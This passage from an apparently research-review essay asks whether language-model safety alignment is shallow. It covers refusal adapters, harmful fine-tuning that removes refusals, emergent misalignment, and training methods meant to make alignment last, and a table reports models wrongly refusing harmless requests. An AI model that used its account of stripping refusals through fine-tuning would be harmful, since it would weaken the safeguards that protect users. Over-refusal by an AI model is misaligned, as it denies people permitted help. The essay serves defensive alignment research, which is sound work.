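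Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to Chen's definition of superficial knowledge because they see no reason to count only what a linear output layer can learn. In their tests on Olmo3-7B, training that layer alone produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

### From a rank-1 adapter to "alignment is shallow"

The argument from small adapters usually goes something like this:

1. A rank-1 adapter can teach a model to refuse harmful requests.
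2. So refusing requires only a small change to the model.
3. So alignment training makes only a small change.
4. So alignment is superficial and easy to remove.

The first statement is true of at least some models. The second is true only if "small" refers to the number of directions or parameters. A rank-1 update can affect every answer the model gives, and its effect can be large if its multiplier is high, like the 256 in *An Emergent Mirage*.

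A small update can also use much larger structures already in the model. A refusal adapter, for example, probably relies on the model's existing ability to recognize harm. Similarly, a rank-1 adapter could make a model reply "I don't play chess" to every question about chess, but only because the model can already recognize such questions.

Claim 3 does not follow from claim 2, because the smallest change that works may not be the change that training makes. Full fine-tuning showed that the two can differ greatly for refusals. Zong and colleagues' transplants also suggest that refusal training leaves useful changes in many MLP layers. A researcher who wants to know what alignment training did to a model has to examine that model, because a separately trained adapter may produce the same behavior through a smaller change.

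The last step assumes that a behavior that is easy to add is also easy to remove. Suppose a model refuses whenever any one of ten components pushes it toward refusal. Adding one such component is enough to produce refusal, but removing refusal requires disabling all ten. If the model instead refuses only when all ten push toward refusal, the behavior is hard to add and easy to remove. We can distinguish these cases only by testing removal.

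Refusals often prove fragile when researchers try to remove them. In one of Qi and colleagues' experiments, six steps of training on a small harmful dataset raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The experiment used no adapter, so the problem isn't specific to low-rank updates. The result is good evidence that refusals have weak resistance to later change.

The success of small adapters is weaker evidence that nothing remains of the safety training or of what it relied on. The chess adapter would stop a model from playing chess, but that wouldn't mean the model's chess skill was superficial. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model, which raised the share of its answers with the worst harm rating from 0% to 96%. They largely reversed this by applying a fixed linear adjustment to the model's token scores, which they had learned earlier by comparing the pretrained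 and chat models. The share fell to 8%, so the fine-tuned model's scores must still have contained most of the information needed to decide when to refuse.

Refusal is also only one part of alignment, and perhaps an unusually easy part to train, because the same response can answer millions of requests. Learning new facts takes much more capacity, and Chen's output matrix didn't fully reproduce the chat models' gains in mathematics or truthfulness. We can't assume that a result about refusals applies to all of these.

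Emergent misalignment is a better reason to doubt the durability of alignment than the success of refusal adapters. A rank-1 adapter can cause harmful answers on many subjects, so at least some broad dispositions are also easy to change. This is worrying whether or not the adapter mainly strengthens tendencies the model already has.

Researchers have not settled the related question of whether safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, still describes this as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions.

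### Can training make alignment deeper?

The success of small adapters does show that alignment training is shallow in output positions, meaning that it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Training a model to refuse later in an answer doesn't take much data. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with answers that ended in a refusal. In half of the cases, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to preserve its other behavior.

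The new training taught the model to recover from a harmful opening. The original model continued such answers harmfully 42 to 57% of the time, depending on the length of the opening, compared with 3 to 5% after the new training. The model also became more resistant to other kinds of attack, though the improvement was smaller in some tests. Its win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Further training on harmful data could still undo its safety, so extending alignment to later positions in the output gave only limited resistance to later change.

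Qi and colleagues had more success against fine-tuning when they penalized changes to the first five tokens of an answer. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it. When the training data was an ordinary summarization dataset, the penalty reduced harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.2%, with almost no loss in summary quality. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models on its own servers, but it offers no protection once someone else has the weights and can leave the penalty out.

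The training schedule matters too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training, in which a model learns to favor one answer over another, with a staged version. Staged training suppressed unsafe answers about three times as much in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with ordinary training. Shallowness in output positions therefore depends at least partly on how developers train the model.

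In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomly removed the refusal direction from the activations at different layers and token positions during training, so the model had to learn to refuse without relying on any one layer or position. Across four model families and six kinds of attack, this reduced the attack success rate by about 95%. They did not test resistance to fine-tuning.

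If alignment is fragile because it comes last, starting earlier might help. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) added safety labels to the pretraining text of a model with 1.7 billion weights. Each label followed a passage of up to about 100 words and marked it as safe or unsafe. Post-training continued this practice, so the model learned to check its own answers and stop if it labeled them unsafe.

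With this approach, the model caught 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% when the judgments were introduced only in post-training. It also kept the habit longer during harmful fine-tuning. By the end, it gave unsafe answers 7% of the time, while a conventionally trained model and one pretrained on filtered and rewritten data both exceeded 75%.

However, most of that protection depended on the company running the model, which had to mix a few safety examples into the customer's training data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a judgment. Without these measures, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 7% to 79.5%. Even harmless fine-tuning raised it from 0% to 20.75%. Pretraining had strengthened the habit, but not enough for it to last if someone else controlled the model.

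Li and colleagues also tested whether removing harmful material from pretraining would be enough, using small models and an artificial world of compounds and their effects. With the harmful answers removed, models could still work out many of them from the remaining safe facts, and gave them in 43.2% of cases after harmless fine-tuning. Removing all information about harmful effects nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. When the training text included safety judgments, the model gave harmful answers in 2.2% of cases and its accuracy stayed at 75.0%. Filtering data is therefore unlikely to remove harmful abilities by itself, because a model can develop them by combining harmless knowledge.

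### Does it matter which weights the training changes?

None of these methods for deeper alignment compared training the attention layers with training the MLPs. The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who trained all the weights of three pretrained models in three ways. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Another added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third, ORPO, trained the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on StrongREJECT, followed by the percentage of harmless requests refused on XSTest:

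| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

The researchers looked for the components responsible for refusals by swapping activations between prompts, much as Weng and colleagues did. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after supervised training was an attention head that worked against refusal. With reasoning added, the largest effect came from an MLP near the end of the network, which promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods. Where a model computes refusals therefore seems to depend on both its architecture and its training method, even when training can change every weight.

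The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because ORPO used a different selection of prompts. Some component rankings were also unstable, especially for Gemma after ORPO. In two runs of that model, 7% of harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method achieved all three properties they wanted: refusals that don't depend on a few components, safety without a loss of ability, and safety behavior that developers can correct with small edits. The third property may conflict with making safety behavior resistant to later change, because if a developer can correct a model's refusals with a small edit, someone else may be able to remove them with one.

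Choosing which weights to train might still affect how long alignment lasts, but it can't restrict which weights someone trains later. If a developer trains only a model's MLPs for safety, a person with access to the weights can still train the attention layers.
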